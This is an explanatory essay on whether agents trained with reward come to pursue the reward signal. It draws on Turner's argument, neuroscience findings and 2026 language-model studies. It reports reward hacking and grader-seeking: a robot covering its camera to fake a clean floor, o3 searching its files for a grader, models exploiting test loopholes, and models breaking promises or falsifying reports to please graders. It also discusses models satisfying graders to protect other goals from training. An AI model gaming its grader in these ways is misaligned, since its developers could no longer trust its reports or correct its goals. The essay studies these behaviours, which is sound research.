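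### Agents that plan, and agents that learn to plan

Participants in a 2024 online discussion of Turner's essay gave examples of systems that do seem to aim at reward. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, simulates many sequences of moves and favours those with the highest estimated chance of winning. A language model can write several answers and return the one that a separate reward model scores highest. Both systems search for a high score while running.

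AlphaGo pursues winning positions, which its designers reward, rather than the reward signal as a physical event. This is limited evidence about agents trained with reward in general, because AlphaGo's simulations contain only the board, so it can never consider a plan to change the recorded result by tampering with the computer.

Another reply applies even to the methods in Turner's note, because a policy trained without planning can learn something like planning. If a network chooses between two levers and receives no input, training can only teach it to prefer one of them. When the better lever changes, the network keeps choosing the old one until further training slowly reverses its preference. This behaviour fits Turner's account well.

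Now give the network a memory and let it see its past rewards. Suppose the better lever pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap with a probability of 5% before each choice. If the network was certain that left was better, an ideal calculation after one unpaid left choice gives

$$P(\text{left is better}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 0.83$$

After a second unrewarded choice, the probability falls to 0.49, so the network should switch. A well-trained network can approximate this calculation without changing its connections, as Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model did.

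Defenders of this reply conclude that the network now pursues reward. But it may only be using past rewards as evidence about the levers, much as de Font-Reaulx proposes that minds use reward signals. A network shown a green light whenever a payment was made, but not the payment itself, would learn to switch in the same way. To find out what the network pursues, an experimenter would have to vary the light, the payment and the better lever independently.

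Planning takes a lot of computation, so designers often train a policy to copy a planner's choices with less computation. This policy need not represent reward at all.

Participants also disagreed about people, who plan many of their important decisions. People sacrifice themselves for others, and many say they would refuse a machine that gave them a simulated life of the most rewarding experiences possible. This suggests that they pursue the things that have rewarded them rather than reward itself, as Turner argues. One participant with a background in neuroscience replied that people do pursue reward but estimate it badly, because they imagine their family's grief so vividly that it outweighs everything the machine offers. On this view, a more capable planner would pursue reward more accurately. The reply is hard to test because it can explain both accepting the machine and refusing it.

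Part of the dispute is about what "reward" means. Some of the texts Turner criticises use the word for things such as food and water, which an animal is assumed to value. In that sense, animals pursue rewards almost by definition, but it doesn't follow that they pursue a signal in the brain.

### Three designs

The disagreement is easier to resolve for particular designs than for "agents trained with reward" in general.

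| Design | Where value sits | Does the agent consult value when it chooses? | Does the running system represent reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained against a baseline | In a separate estimate used for training | No | Not by design, though it may learn to |
| Agent that picks the action with the highest learned value | In a stored number for each action | Yes | Only as a total of expected reward |
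| Planner with a reward model | In a score worked out for each plan | Yes | Yes, as a prediction for each outcome |

Suppose the cleaning robot earns 1 point for a clean camera image and loses 0.2 points for the energy it uses to clean. It could earn the full point without cleaning by covering the camera with a picture of a clean floor, but it has never done so.

A robot with only a policy keeps cleaning, because training has never strengthened covering the camera. A robot that compares learned values also keeps cleaning, because cleaning has a value of 0.8 and covering still has its starting value of 0. If this second robot occasionally covers the camera at random and its learning rate is 0.1, the value of covering exceeds that of cleaning after 16 tries. The policy-only robot would also shift towards covering if it tried it, because covering earns 1 point, which is more than the baseline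 of 0.8.

The planner could cover the camera without ever having tried it, depending on what its reward model scores. If the model scores camera images, covering scores 1 and cleaning 0.8, so the robot covers the camera. If it scores the state of the floor, covering scores 0 and the robot cleans. Both models would fit the training data perfectly, because the image and the floor always agreed during training. Even an agent that explicitly maximises predicted reward may therefore pursue something other than the reward signal.

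Each design resembles some neural findings, but none matches them completely. The policy with a baseline best fits the mice that learned to collect water in Coddington and colleagues' experiment. It fits Miller and colleagues' rats less well, because the rats seemed to use learned values to plan.

Rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex still responded to a cue that had been directly paired with food. This finding is the closest match to agents that compare stored values, but a stored tendency to respond could also explain it. Striatal signals described as "action values" could likewise reflect response tendencies.

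Rats that approached the salt lever as soon as they needed salt resemble the planner only in recalculating the lever's worth from a remembered outcome. Their behaviour does not show that they have a model of their own reward signal or search through sequences of actions.

### What brains can and cannot tell us about machines

A neural code for value is weak evidence that a system pursues its reward signal, since the system may use that value only as a baseline for learning. Even if a cleaning robot does use values to plan its actions, it may assign them to clean floors rather than to the points it receives as reward.

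The same caution applies to *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes "dopamine neurons" in language models, the networks that produce text in systems such as ChatGPT. The researchers split a model's answer into paragraphs and estimated the expected reward at each break by having the model finish the answer many times. If a paragraph raised the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, the prediction error was +0.4. They then trained a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to predict these errors. Such a probe can show that the network contains information about likely success, but not that the network uses this information to choose its words or that it values success.

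A signal that trains an agent can also become something the agent pursues, if the agent can represent the signal and act on it. Dopamine acts as a learning signal, yet Millard and colleagues' rats came to expect strong stimulation of their dopamine neurons and worked to get it.

Language models have an unusual opportunity to aim at reward, because they may have read about how developers train and score language models before their own reward training begins. A rat learns about stimulation only by receiving it. Rat studies therefore provide little evidence about how often language models will aim at reward, and researchers have to study the models directly.

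### Do language models aim at their graders?

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where an automated grader scores each answer. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined a part of o3's training that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. As this training went on, its reasoning referred more often to how someone might be scoring or monitoring the model, and the model searched its files for a grader more often.

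Longer reasoning did not explain the rise, which also appeared in more recent training runs. Although the model reasoned about the grader, successful cheating remained very rare during this part of training. Later training reduced the share of answers with reasoning about the grader from 54.9% to 2.7% in one test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in another. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the large drop meant that the model had stopped considering the grader or had only stopped writing about it.

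*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) suggests that this kind of reasoning can come before cheating. The researchers rewarded models for passing coding tests with three known loopholes. The models began to reason about what the tests checked before they regularly exploited the loopholes. When the researchers closed some loopholes, the models exploited the remaining ones. Rewarding only correct solutions suppressed the cheating, but it quickly returned when the researchers brought back the faulty tests.

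The best test so far changes what a model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers kept the preferences out of the model's instructions because the model might have recognised a test and responded accordingly.

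The experiment must make the grader and the developers disagree, so that following the grader means going against the developers. Otherwise, a model could follow the grader to please its developers. In early trials, models that learned what one authority preferred often assumed that the others preferred it too.

The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They tested versions of o3 saved at different points in its training, again without safety training:

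| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both conditions. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence on harmless choices of coding style also grew during training, while the balance among the other authorities changed much less. The rise was clear in some sets and uncertain in others.

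To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The grader's preference shifted one style choice by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. The invented documents never mentioned the model's method of cheating, so the training seems to have produced a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

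The main limits are that the increase during training was seen in only one run, and that training on invented documents may change more than the intended belief. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent, since both early copies broke their promise less often than the original model.

Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activity to work against that representation, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does.

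These results make Turner's prediction doubtful as a general rule for language models, although his essay set aside the effects of pretraining. They do not show that the models value reward above everything else. A model might satisfy its grader as an end in itself or to keep training from changing its other goals, and the experiment counts both as reward-seeking. Researchers could try to separate the two by also teaching the model that the grader's verdict will no longer affect it. A model that seeks approval as an end in itself should still follow the grader, while one protecting another goal should stop.
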